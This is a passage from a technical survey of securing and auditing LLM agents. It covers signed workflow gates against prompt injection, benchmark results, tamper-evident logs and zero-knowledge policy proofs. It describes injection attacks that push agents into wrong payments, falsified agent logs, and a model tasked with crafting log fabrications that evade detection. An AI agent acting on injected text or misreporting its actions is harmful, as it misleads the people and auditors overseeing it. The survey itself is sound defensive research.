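Here a is a tool call, and L is the set of calls that fit a template the controller has released. The term negl(λ) is a probability that becomes vanishingly small as λ, which sets the strength of the cryptography, increases.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, even after seeing other signatures made with it, and that nobody can find two blocks with the same digest. An attacker would have to break one of these assumptions to get an unauthorised call through by forging the head or substituting a block. The attacker may well be able to mislead the planner with unsigned text, but unsigned text cannot release a template, so the verifier still compares the planner's call with the step the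 accountant signed.

The formula is less strict than the system it describes. L covers every template released so far, so repeating step 1 during step 3 would not violate the formula. The real gate would reject the repeated call because it accepts only calls that fit the current step.

Weng and colleagues assume that the company assigns permissions to staff by role, but they leave connecting those roles to the signing keys to future work. They also assume that the server's hardware is trustworthy and that staff keep their keys secure.

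### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. Code checks the resulting data to see whether the task and the attack succeeded, because hidden text that fooled an agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The table shows Weng and colleagues' results without any defence and with NCS.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
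|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that Weng and colleagues used about 36 cases per condition. A difference of 5.6 percentage points would then be two cases. The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came from an attack that succeeds if the agent's written answer mentions a certain hotel, which a gate on tool calls cannot prevent.

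They also tested four other defences. With DeepSeek-Chat, 63.9% of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, and 19.4% succeeded against FIDES. Only 2.8% succeeded against FATH, which has the model use tags to separate authorised content from the rest, but FATH also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Because FATH depends on the model using the tags properly, Weng and colleagues tried two attacks designed against it. These succeeded in 5% to 54% of cases on other tasks.

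The closest competitor was Progent, in which a language model writes a set of minimum permissions for each task. Progent let some attacks through with the weaker models, which wrote permissions that were too broad. With the stronger Kimi 2.6, neither defence let any through. Under attack, NCS completed more of the banking tasks than Progent (86.8%, compared with 77.1%) but fewer of the email and calendar tasks (76.0%, compared with 88.0%).

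If a defence requires a signed list of steps, somebody has to write one for every task. AgentDojo comes with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. If the signed lists came from those sequences, the planner received much of the solution, which the other defences did not provide. This might be why GPT-5 Reasoning did slightly better with NCS even when there was no attack, though a difference of two cases could also be chance.

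### Changed arguments and adaptive attacks

In the next test, the attacker tries to make the agent use the right tool with the wrong arguments, for example to pay the wrong account. Weng and colleagues adapted 85 cases from InjecAgent, combining five financial tools with 17 tools that read data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 51.8% with DeepSeek-Chat and 9.4% with GPT-5 Reasoning. GPT-5 Reasoning was less resistant than its low rate suggests, because it produced a valid tool call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and eight of those followed the attacker.

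NCS reduced all three figures to zero. This was certain if the code worked, because the signed templates contained the correct arguments. The results also omit how many correct payments went through, so a gate that refused every payment would have scored just as well.

The adaptive tests used software that searches for text likely to make a particular model obey. Over 100 attack instructions, this raised the success rate against an unprotected Llama3-8B from 3% to 84% but did not increase the 33% rate against Vicuna-7B. With NCS, no attack succeeded against either model, although Llama3-8B still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases. This is good evidence that the gate does not depend on the model's resistance. A harder test would instead search for harmful calls that fit the signed template.

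None of these attacks tampered with the signed list. An unsigned version of the same templates, kept where the agent could not alter it, would have blocked the same calls. The results therefore support checking arguments against a fixed plan, and only the small test with the altered blocks evaluates the signatures. Weng and colleagues did not include an unsigned version in their comparison.

### Results on office work

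*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company in which agents use office tools and talk to simulated colleagues. It has 175 tasks and gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025). Weng and colleagues used 30 of the tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

| Condition | Tasks fully completed | Average checkpoint score | Attacks that succeeded |
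|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 5 of 30 | 32.8% | – |
| No attack, NCS | 4 of 30 | 26.9% | – |
| Attack, no defence | 1 of 30 | 20.1% | 6 of 30 |
| Attack, NCS | 4 of 30 | 22.5% | 0 of 30 |

NCS appears to have reduced the number of completed tasks when there was no attack and increased it when there was one, but the differences are too small to establish either effect. A separate "utility" score fell with NCS in both conditions, from 49.0% to 40.5% without an attack and from 36.8% to 31.8% with one.

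Under attack, NCS took about 18 times as long as an unprotected agent, mainly because each refusal could make the planner start again. Cryptography added almost none of the delay.

### Harm inside a valid template

If a template fixes the recipient of an email but leaves the text open, the agent can still send false or harmful text to the right person. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's calendar and emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, hidden text in the calendar cannot add another email or change the address, but it can change the body of the email. Similarly, text hidden in the ledger could make the finance agent report a false total to the director.

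The accountant could avoid this by having ordinary code compute the total and insert it in an email with fixed wording. But fixed wording doesn't work for some tasks. In one of the office tasks, the agent has to design a career ladder for the company's staff, with room for creativity, so nobody can write the text in advance.

Wide limits on other arguments have a similar effect. A template that allows payments of up to 5,000 to any of 200 approved suppliers would let a misled planner pay the wrong one. The accountant could specify the supplier and the amount in the template, but may not know the amount until the agent has read the invoice.

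*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to study agents with fixed plans. In one example, a user approves a reply to an email without fixing its text, and a misled model uses up the approval to send private data, so the user's reply is never sent. Approving the exact reply prevents this but leaves one small leak, because an attacker who can time the messages precisely might learn whether the private data was identical to the approved reply.

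Dongol also proves that an agent leaks nothing extra if, before reading any outside text, it permanently loses every tool an attacker could misuse. The proof covers attacks that each add a single tool call at a moment the attacker chose in advance. The accountant cannot apply this remedy to the email tool, because the agent has to send the report after reading the ledger.

### Bad plans and unpredictable work

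If the accountant enters the wrong address for the finance director, NCS will refuse every address except the wrong one.

The accountant may also have taken the plan from somebody else. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) studies collections of workflows that many agents share, where tampering reduced agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. As a defence, agents sign records of their own successful runs, and anyone who downloads a workflow can check whether it is consistent with those records. This check detected about 80% of the tampered workflows, but it relies partly on a language model's judgment and assumes that most contributing agents are honest, so the accountant would still have to read the plan before signing it.

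For some work, nobody can write the plan in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so AgentDojo hardly tests this limit. All 60 tasks in the *AgentDyn* benchmark require it, and defences built around an initial plan, including CaMeL, were much less useful there. *AgentDyn* did not test NCS, but NCS plans are at least as rigid. Each block leads to exactly one next block, so the accountant cannot write "if the total is above 10,000, ask the director first" without signing a separate chain for each case.

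For open-ended work, Weng and colleagues suggest signing each step as it arises. Gennaro and Rohatgi's method for live broadcasts does this by putting a new public key in each block to verify the next one. Signing this way would produce a trustworthy record, but nobody would have approved the steps beforehand, so a gate would still need another basis for allowing or blocking them.

### When an ordinary workflow engine would do

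A workflow engine is conventional software that runs a fixed series of steps. It could read the ledger, add up the entries and email the total to the finance director without using a language model, so there would be no model for hidden text in the ledger to mislead. In NCS, the planner has less to do as the templates become stricter, and once every argument is fixed, it only copies values that the verifier already has.

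A language model is more useful when a step involves ordinary language, such as finding the amount due on invoices with different layouts. Even then, an engine can run the steps and call the model only for that task. *SPA* (2026) describes such a system, in which a deterministic interpreter follows a verified plan exactly, including its conditions and loops. Only a separate model with no tools reads untrusted text, as in FIDES. That model can still give a wrong answer, so the limits on arguments remain important.

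Signatures are useful with or without a language model. If another department or an outside contractor runs the engine, the accountant's signature would reveal whether anyone there had edited the workflow. Ordinary access controls would usually be enough if the accountant's own team writes the workflow and controls the engine.

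## Tamper-evident records of what an agent did

A signed workflow shows what the accountant approved, but not what the agent did. If 550 has left the company's account by the evening, the finance director will probably check the agent's log first.

### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

The framework that runs an agent usually also writes the log, so nobody else can confirm that the log is complete or true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. It found none, and a model from another vendor also found none. Three of the frameworks kept only a log written by their own software, and the other thirteen kept no comparable record.

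Such a log can mislead even when nobody intends it to. SWE-agent, a widely used framework for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but it logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing for reasons like this in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

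Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. People did worse than either model, flagging 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals by majority vote. The alterations were subtle enough that a strong model could not reliably identify them even with the original alongside, so readers would probably catch a larger share of clumsier alterations.

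### A hash chain for three entries

A hash chain can reveal changes to a log after the software has written it. Unlike the chain in NCS, a log's chain has to run forwards, since nobody knows the next entry yet. In the same notation as before, the rule is:

digest i = H(entry i ‖ digest i−1)

The table shows the finance agent's day, again with invented digests.

| Entry | Contents | Digest of the previous entry | Its own digest |
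|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer 200, completed | – | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Transfer 200, completed | 3fa1 | 92bd |
| 3 | Transfer 150, refused, over the daily limit | 92bd | d07c |

Suppose somebody changes the second transfer to 20. The digest of entry 2 becomes 5e60, but entry 3 still contains 92bd, so anyone who recomputes the digests will find the mismatch. The editor can make the chain consistent again by writing 5e60 into entry 3, which changes that entry's digest to 18f4.

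If the recorder signs every entry, only an editor with its private key can make this repair. Dembowski claims at the start of the AgentLedger draft that neither the agent nor its operator can change a record without detection, but acknowledges in the security section that anyone who controls the key and can write to the file can rebuild the entire chain.

Giving the latest digest, called the head, to an outsider solves this problem. If an auditor received d07c at six o'clock, a rebuilt chain that ends in 18f4 will not match it. The table shows which kinds of tampering each measure reveals.

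| What somebody does | Chain only | Chain with signed entries | Signed chain with its head lodged outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain without the key | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain with the key | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
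| Never records a transfer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Deleting entry 3 leaves no break because no later entry contains its digest. The head lodged with the outsider reveals the deletion, but it protects only the entries that existed when the outsider received it. If the company lodges a head every midnight, anyone with the key can rewrite that day's entries before midnight.

The outsider must also be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log controlled by the operator still requires trust in the operator. Kodathala's gateway exposes the head of its log so the company can store it elsewhere, such as in a public log or in storage that blocks changes.

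### Merkle trees, timestamps and counter-signatures

To check entry 5 against the head of a chain, an auditor also needs every later entry, which may include payments the auditor has no reason to see. A Merkle tree avoids this. For eight entries, software computes eight digests, then hashes them in pairs to get four, then two, and finally one, called the root. To show that entry 5 belongs to the tree, the company supplies that entry and three digests: one for entry 6, one for entries 7 and 8 together, and one for entries 1 to 4. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the lodged root. For 1,000 entries, ten digests are enough.

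*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups an agent's log entries in this way and publishes the roots on a blockchain. A company can also send a root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time to prove that the root existed by then. *Mandato* (2026) uses ordinary timestamps and aims to adopt "qualified" ones, which come from providers approved under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. The roots would then have a legal presumption of integrity.

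A timestamping service signs any digest it receives, so a dishonest operator could have two versions of the log stamped and later present whichever one suited it. Sending the log's heads to a particular auditor gives better protection than a timestamp alone, because an auditor who expects exactly one head each day would notice a second.

The system that carries out the action can provide stronger evidence. For each transfer, the bank could sign a receipt with a key that the company does not have. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts from the receiving side and describes an open specification called Agent Receipts, in which the server that provides a tool signs its response. The company cannot forge such a receipt, but it can hide one, so an auditor should get copies directly from the bank.

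Dembowski suggests that a separate service co-sign every receipt, so that anyone rewriting the log would need two keys. The service's signature would be less useful than one from somebody who observed the action, because it would not show whether the bank had paid.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a model's output may report a tool call that never happened. The software that runs the tools attaches a message authentication code to each receipt, using a key the model never has, so the model cannot forge a valid receipt. The operator has the key and could forge one, so the receipts protect well against the model's mistakes but are poor evidence in a dispute with the operator.

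Companies may also have to delete old data, and deleting an entry breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives them the choice of keeping the Merkle roots and proofs for the deleted entries or accepting a date before which nobody can verify the full set. Kodathala's gateway keeps each entry but erases the sensitive data in it. The chain can still be verified because it covers only digests of that data.

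### Two draft formats

Dembowski's Proof-of-Behavior protocol comes from the AgentLedger project. The Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (Stone 2026, *AIVS*) packages the log of a whole session in one file that a company can email to an auditor. Both the protocol and the standard use SHA-256, a common hash function, and Ed25519, a common signature scheme.

| Field or feature | AgentLedger | AIVS |
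|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A receipt for each action | A row for each action, and a bundle for each session |
| Agent's identity | Public key in every receipt | Public key once per bundle |
| Person or organisation responsible | Named in every receipt | No field |
| Link to the previous entry | Digest of the whole receipt except its signature | Digest of seven fields |
| Tool and type of action | Covered by the digest | Covered by the digest |
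| Arguments | Optional digest, itself covered | Text with passwords and keys removed, not covered |
| Result | Digest, itself covered | Text that may be shortened, not covered |
| Error message | Covered | Not covered |
| Policy in force | Digest, required if there is a gate | No field |
| Refused action | Marked "denied" | No separate status |
| Cost of the action | No field | Covered |
| Time | Reported by the recorder | Reported by the recorder |
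| Signature | Required on every receipt | Optional, one for the session |
| Links to other records | Can refer to another agent's receipt | Can refer to the previous bundle |
| What the auditor receives | A file of receipts | An archive with the log, a description, the signature, the public key and a checking program |

The most serious weakness in AIVS is that its digests omit an action's arguments and error messages. If the finance agent's log used this format, somebody could change the amount of the second transfer, which is an argument, from 200 to 20, and the chain would still verify. They could also delete the error message on the refused transfer of 150, which would make it look completed. The signature would not reveal either change, since it covers only the digests.

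Stone says that the chain detects a change to any field, but also says that it intentionally leaves out the arguments, results and errors so that a recorder can shorten long results and remove secrets without breaking the chain. AgentLedger and Kodathala's gateway allow the same edits by hashing the data separately and putting that digest in the chain.

A plain digest does not always keep the data private. Anyone who knows that a digest stands for an amount below 500 can hash every possible amount until one matches. *Mandato* instead uses commitments, which normally mix a secret random value into the hash. The company can later reveal the amount and prove that it has not changed.

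AIVS bundles also do not contain everything an auditor needs to rule out tampering. Anyone who edits a covered field in an unsigned bundle can recompute the whole chain. A signature alone does not solve this, because the editor can sign again with a new key and put the matching public key in the bundle, so the auditor needs to know the right key from another source. The auditor should not rely on the bundle's checking program either, because it comes from the party under audit. Stone also publishes a copy of the program separately.

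AgentLedger's main weakness is the timing of its entries. The recorder stores and signs a "denied" receipt before it tells the agent about the refusal, but in the draft's sequence it stores the signed receipt for a permitted action only after the action has run. If the software crashes after the bank pays but before the recorder stores the receipt, the log could have a reliable entry for the refused payment of 150 and none for the completed payment of 200. The draft forbids execution if the recorder cannot store a denial, although a denied action should not run in any case. It has no such rule for permitted actions, where it would matter more. Writing a signed "pending" entry before each payment would fix much of this problem.

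Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit, and neither is a standard. Dembowski's draft dates from April and expires on 22 October 2026 unless Dembowski renews it. Stone's second version of AIVS, issued on 4 September, expires on 8 March 2027. It fixes a flaw in the March version, which joined the fields with colons before hashing them, so two different rows could have the same digest if a field contained a colon. W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which Stone co-chairs, uses AIVS as a starting point for discussion, but this does not make AIVS a web standard.

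### Four claims about a record

Vendors often describe a log as "verified" without specifying what somebody has verified. The table separates four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who else must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is unchanged | A chain or tree that covers the whole entry | An outsider who keeps the head or root |
| It came from this key | A valid signature | Somebody who can confirm whose key it is |
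| No entry is missing | A record of every action that the audited party did not write | An independent witness, such as the bank |
| It describes what happened | A matching record from whoever carried out the action, or a recorder that observed it | An independent witness or a trusted recorder |

A signature supports the second claim without a witness, although Stone acknowledges that a signer could later say somebody stole the key.

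The third claim, that the record is complete, causes the most confusion. Stone writes that AIVS lets anyone verify that every action in the session is accounted for, and *Mandato* also claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The chain can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that the recorder failed to log an action. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

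Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of an agent's own records can establish that the agent took only approved actions. Suppose an agent makes two approved transfers and logs both. If it also made an unapproved transfer and didn't log it, the log would be identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. A verdict that the agent made only approved transfers would be wrong in the second case. Signatures and a lodged head don't help, because the missing transfer affects neither.

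Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support. Zhao imagines a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The agent's log, the mail gateway's log and the approval log each have a different writer. If the gateway delivered an email from the agent and a complete approval log has no entry for it, that one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every delivery to an approval.

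In one variation, the gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent an email by another route, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on the extra email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. The finance director would face a similar question if the bank statement showed 550 and the agent's log showed 400. The statement would prove that the log does not cover all the spending, but not that the agent spent the other 150.

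### Testing an independent witness

Dai and colleagues built a way to record a coding agent's actions independently of the framework that runs it. One part logs everything that passes between the framework and the model, and another logs the programs the agent starts and the files it changes. The framework cannot write to either log. Software then compares these logs with the framework's own to find actions missing from the framework's log and entries that were invented or altered.

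The researchers first made a framework falsify its own log, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The framework's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the log was false from the start rather than altered later, but the comparison exposed the falsification in every run.

In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before producing any logs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The model found one gap, and all 35 attempts to exploit it succeeded. After a one-line fix, the next 50 attempts all failed, but the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one framework.

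Evidence of an action has to be recorded close to the action itself. In 11 runs, the framework changed a failed test result into a pass before sending it to the model, so the log of messages contained the same false result. The log of programs exposed the change every time because it held the test program's own failure signal. For a payment, the equivalent evidence is the bank's record. A log of messages between the agent and the model would show only that the agent had requested a transfer and what outcome was reported to the model.

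This approach also requires trust in whoever runs the outside record. Dai and colleagues compared their record of 708 calls with the model provider's copies and found no differences, but they tested only one provider. The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they do not show how well the comparison would work for an agent that runs for days.

A recorder outside the agent also needs a way to record uncertain outcomes. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes tool calls that succeed, fail while running, are rejected by the tool before running, or end in a crash. It records a crash as executed but unsuccessful, so the agent cannot cite the call as proof that it finished the task. But a bank transfer, for example, may have gone through before the crash, and only the bank can confirm whether it did.

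Even if all four claims hold, the agent may not have done the task properly. *RAILS* (2026) explains that an authentic record of tool calls does not show that the calls met the obligation behind them. For example, a genuine bank receipt for a payment of 200 to a supplier does not show that the company owed the supplier 200.

Records also do not prevent a bad payment, because only a gate that checks the payment beforehand can stop it. If the gate wrongly allows the transfer of 150, a perfect log will show when the payment happened and which key signed the entry, but the money will already be gone. The log may still help the company recover the money or fix the gate before the next payment.

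### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article does not mention hashes, signatures or tamper-evidence, although sellers of logging products commonly claim that the Act requires tamper-evident or cryptographically signed logs.

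Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify which records to keep or who should write them.

These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

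Many agents will not be high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably would be, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices does not obviously belong to any of the groups above. Zhao notes that two technical standards on logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are close to completion, and these may give more detail.

Stone describes AIVS as satisfying the content requirements of Article 19, another of the Act's provisions on logs, but also notes that Article 19 specifies no format. Compliance will depend on which events a company's system records, and a signed archive can leave out the relevant ones. A company may still have good reasons to sign its logs and lodge the head of each log with an outsider, such as a dispute with a customer or a bank, but it should not buy a product because it thinks Article 12 requires it.

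## Zero-knowledge and replay proofs that an action met a policy

An auditor who checks a signed log usually reads the payments in it, some of which may be confidential, such as staff salaries. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the payments met the policy without revealing the amounts.

Researchers have also built proofs of two other statements about agents: that a particular language model produced an output, and that running the model again gives a similar output. People can easily mistake either proof for evidence that an action met a policy. The table compares the three statements from the position of the verifier, the person or program that checks the proof.

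| Statement | What the verifier sees | What the verifier must trust | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action satisfies the policy | The policy, commitments to the hidden data, and the proof | The proof system, the translation of the policy, and whoever supplied the data | The data may be false or incomplete |
| A given model produced the output | A commitment to the model, the proof, and usually the prompt and output | The proof system and the exact definition of the model's calculation | The model may have chosen a forbidden action |
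| A repeated run gives a similar output | Both outputs, or a proof that they are similar | Whoever reruns the model, and the record of its input | The model may make the same forbidden choice twice |

### Proving that three transfers total at most 500

Suppose the finance agent reports transfers of 200, 200 and 50. The company first publishes a commitment to each amount, which hides the amount but prevents the company from changing it later.

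The company then compiles the policy into a circuit, a set of equations that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The equations apply to whole numbers modulo a very large prime p, which means that numbers start again from 0 when they reach p. "At most" is not an equation, so the compiler has to express it through the unspent amount d. With a, b and c as the three transfers, the circuit contains:

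- total = a + b + c
- d = 500 − total
- d = x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂ + … + 256x₈
- xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = 0 for each of the nine values x₀ to x₈

The last line forces each x to be 0 or 1, so the x values are the binary digits of d, and d must lie between 0 and 511. The reported transfers total 450, so d is 50, which equals 32 + 16 + 2, and the equations have a solution. If the transfers were 200, 200 and 150, d would be −50, which is p − 50 modulo p. That is far too large for nine binary digits, so no choice of x values would work.

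The circuit also needs equations that tie a, b and c to the published commitments, and a similar digit check on each amount. Without that check, the company could offset a large transfer with a negative one.

The company's software makes the proof from the amounts, their digits and the secret random values inside the commitments. The auditor's software checks the proof using only the three commitments and the limit. The auditor learns only that there were three amounts and that they total at most 500. If the equations have no solution, nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof.

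Now suppose the agent also sent a transfer of 150, and the company left it out of the commitments.

| Amounts in the commitments | Money actually sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 50 | 450 | The proof passes |
| 200, 200, 150 | 550 | No valid proof exists |
| 200, 200, 50 | 600, including the missing 150 | The proof passes |

The cryptography works correctly in the last case. The three committed amounts do total 450, but they are not all the payments.

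Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, calls this weakness the source-integrity gap. A proof covers the committed values but does not show that they match the system of record, which in this example is the bank's account. Gopalakrishna suggests two ways to narrow the gap, and prefers running the proving software next to the bank's records and having the bank sign the commitment, so that the agent never handles the amount. Otherwise, the bank can send the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment.

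These remedies suit a policy about a single order, the case Gopalakrishna studies, but they are not enough for a policy about a daily total. If the bank signed a commitment to each transfer separately, the company could omit the one for 150, and the other three signatures would still be valid. The bank would have to sign the day's complete list or its total. Even then, neither would include payments from an account at another bank.

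### A gateway that passes proofs between agents

In Gopalakrishna's main example, a trading agent prepares a client's order, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order is worth no more than $10 million. The trading agent would normally either send the amount or state that it is within the limit. Sending the amount discloses more than the risk agent needs. A statement is poor evidence, because prompt injection could make the trading agent claim compliance falsely.

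The alternative is a gateway that contains no language model. It works as follows:

1. The company's governance team signs the policy, including the limit.
2. The gateway issues a single-use number for the request.
3. Software next to the order data commits to the amount and produces a proof tied to that number, the order, the policy version and both agents.
4. The gateway checks the proof and logs the result without the amount.

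Agents cannot write their own policies, because a compromised agent could then register a limit high enough for any order to pass. The common protocols for connecting agents have no place to attach a proof, so Gopalakrishna extended two of them, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, to carry proofs. The gateway refuses any call that lacks a required proof.

Each commitment has the form C = vG + rH, where v is the amount, r is a secret random number, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Adding commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their amounts, so the finance agent's commitments to 200, 200 and 50 add up to a commitment to 450. The verifier can subtract that sum from 500G to get a commitment to 50, without learning any of the amounts. The prover then uses Bulletproofs, an established type of proof that a hidden number lies in a given range, to show that neither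 the spent nor the unspent amount is negative.

Gopalakrishna reports that a proof for a 32-bit number takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to verify on one ordinary virtual processor, and occupies 608 bytes. The detailed results show that these figures are for one range check. A spending limit needs two, so a complete proof probably takes about twice as long, which is still fast enough to gate tool calls. A combined proof of 16 checks on 64-bit numbers took about 173 milliseconds to produce and 13.7 to verify.

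In tests, the gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different order, and policies without the governance team's signature. An agent could not get a proof for a $12.5 million order. Gopalakrishna presents the test of 2,000 random forgery attempts as a check on the software, since the security depends on the published mathematics behind the proof systems.

The design suits data that the verifier should not have. A private client's order is personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to process no more personal data than they need. The proof hides the amount from the risk agent, but the gateway can still see which policy an agent invoked and how often, so a burst of checks on order limits would reveal that the company was trading. If the gate may see the amounts, a running total is enough without a proof.

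### Other designs for policy proofs

Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, proposed policy proofs for agents a year earlier, but they did not run any. They had difficulty building one of the cryptographic libraries, so they simulated each proof with a random delay. They calibrated the delays to a median of 2.79 seconds, so the 2.79-second median they report is an assumption and not a measurement. None of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the simulated attackers never changed their approach after a failure.

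The sample policy lets an agent use data only if the agent's clearance is at least as high as the data's classification. Both numbers are public in the example, so the verifier could compare them directly. A proof would be useful only if at least one of them were secret.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that a proof must cover a four-part relation so that nobody can reuse it for another purpose. Each part prevents a different failure.

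| Part of the relation | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent | Another agent uses the proof |
| The request | A proof for one supplier's payment authorizes a payment to somebody else |
| The context | A proof made under low-risk conditions passes under high-risk ones |
| The policy | The proof no longer shows that the request is permitted |

The proof also includes a time and a single-use number to prevent replay.

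The prototype implements only some of this. It ties a proof to the agent and to the digest of a whole plan, and its policy is built into the circuit. It does not check context, and the public data do not identify the policy version. Producing a proof took 352 milliseconds and verifying it took 309, but both figures include program startup, so they overstate how long the cryptography takes. The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system with small proofs that needs a one-time setup. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

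The prototype may also fail to tie its proof to the plan. Its circuit has only 531 constraints, or equations, while a standard circuit for SHA-256, the hash function it applies to the plan, needs more than 20,000. The prototype therefore probably computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof would not establish that the hashed plan is the one that passed the policy check.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a more general way to turn logic into equations. Each rule becomes a formula that equals 0 if the action satisfies the rule and is positive otherwise:

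- "t equals u" becomes (t − u)²
- "A and B" becomes A + B
- "A or B" becomes A × B

Suppose a rule permits payments of exactly 150 to account 1 or account 2. With m as the amount and r as the account number, the formula is:

(m − 150)² + (r − 1)²(r − 2)²

A payment of 150 to account 2 satisfies the rule because it gives 0, while the same payment to account 5 fails because it gives 16 × 9 = 144. The method also covers repeated calculations, because the prover can supply a table of steps in which each entry points to the one it builds on. To prove that 2² = 4, for example, the table also needs entries for 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1.

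The agent attaches a certificate to its action. The certificate contains the action, the proof, the public data needed to check the proof, and identifiers for the policy, the verification key and the proof system's settings. The receiving system can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculation.

Gabbay stresses that the certificate covers only the compiled claim, so it would still be valid if the policy or the compiler contained a mistake. Gabbay leaves measuring the overhead to future work.

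None of these designs can cover rules that resist formalisation, such as Gopalakrishna's example of whether a message is appropriate for a client.

### Proving which model produced an output

A company that pays for a large language model cannot see which model its provider runs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the provider could save money by using a cheaper version or cutting answers short. Changing the model could also change how an agent behaves.

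*Proofs of Autonomy* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, 2025) proposes tying each of an agent's actions to a fixed "Agent Card", which specifies the agent's configuration, its capabilities and the types of proof it may use. The evidence comes from the encrypted web traffic between the agent and outside services. A company's own copy of that traffic is normally weak evidence, because the company has the encryption keys and could have written the replies itself. In the proposed method, another party takes part in the encryption, so the company cannot forge a reply alone. After an initial setup, verification added less than 2 seconds per interaction for a cryptocurrency-trading agent.

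The method is practical because it needs no changes to the model or the provider's service. However, a record of web traffic can show only that the provider's server returned a certain text, so the verifier still has to trust the provider about which model produced it.

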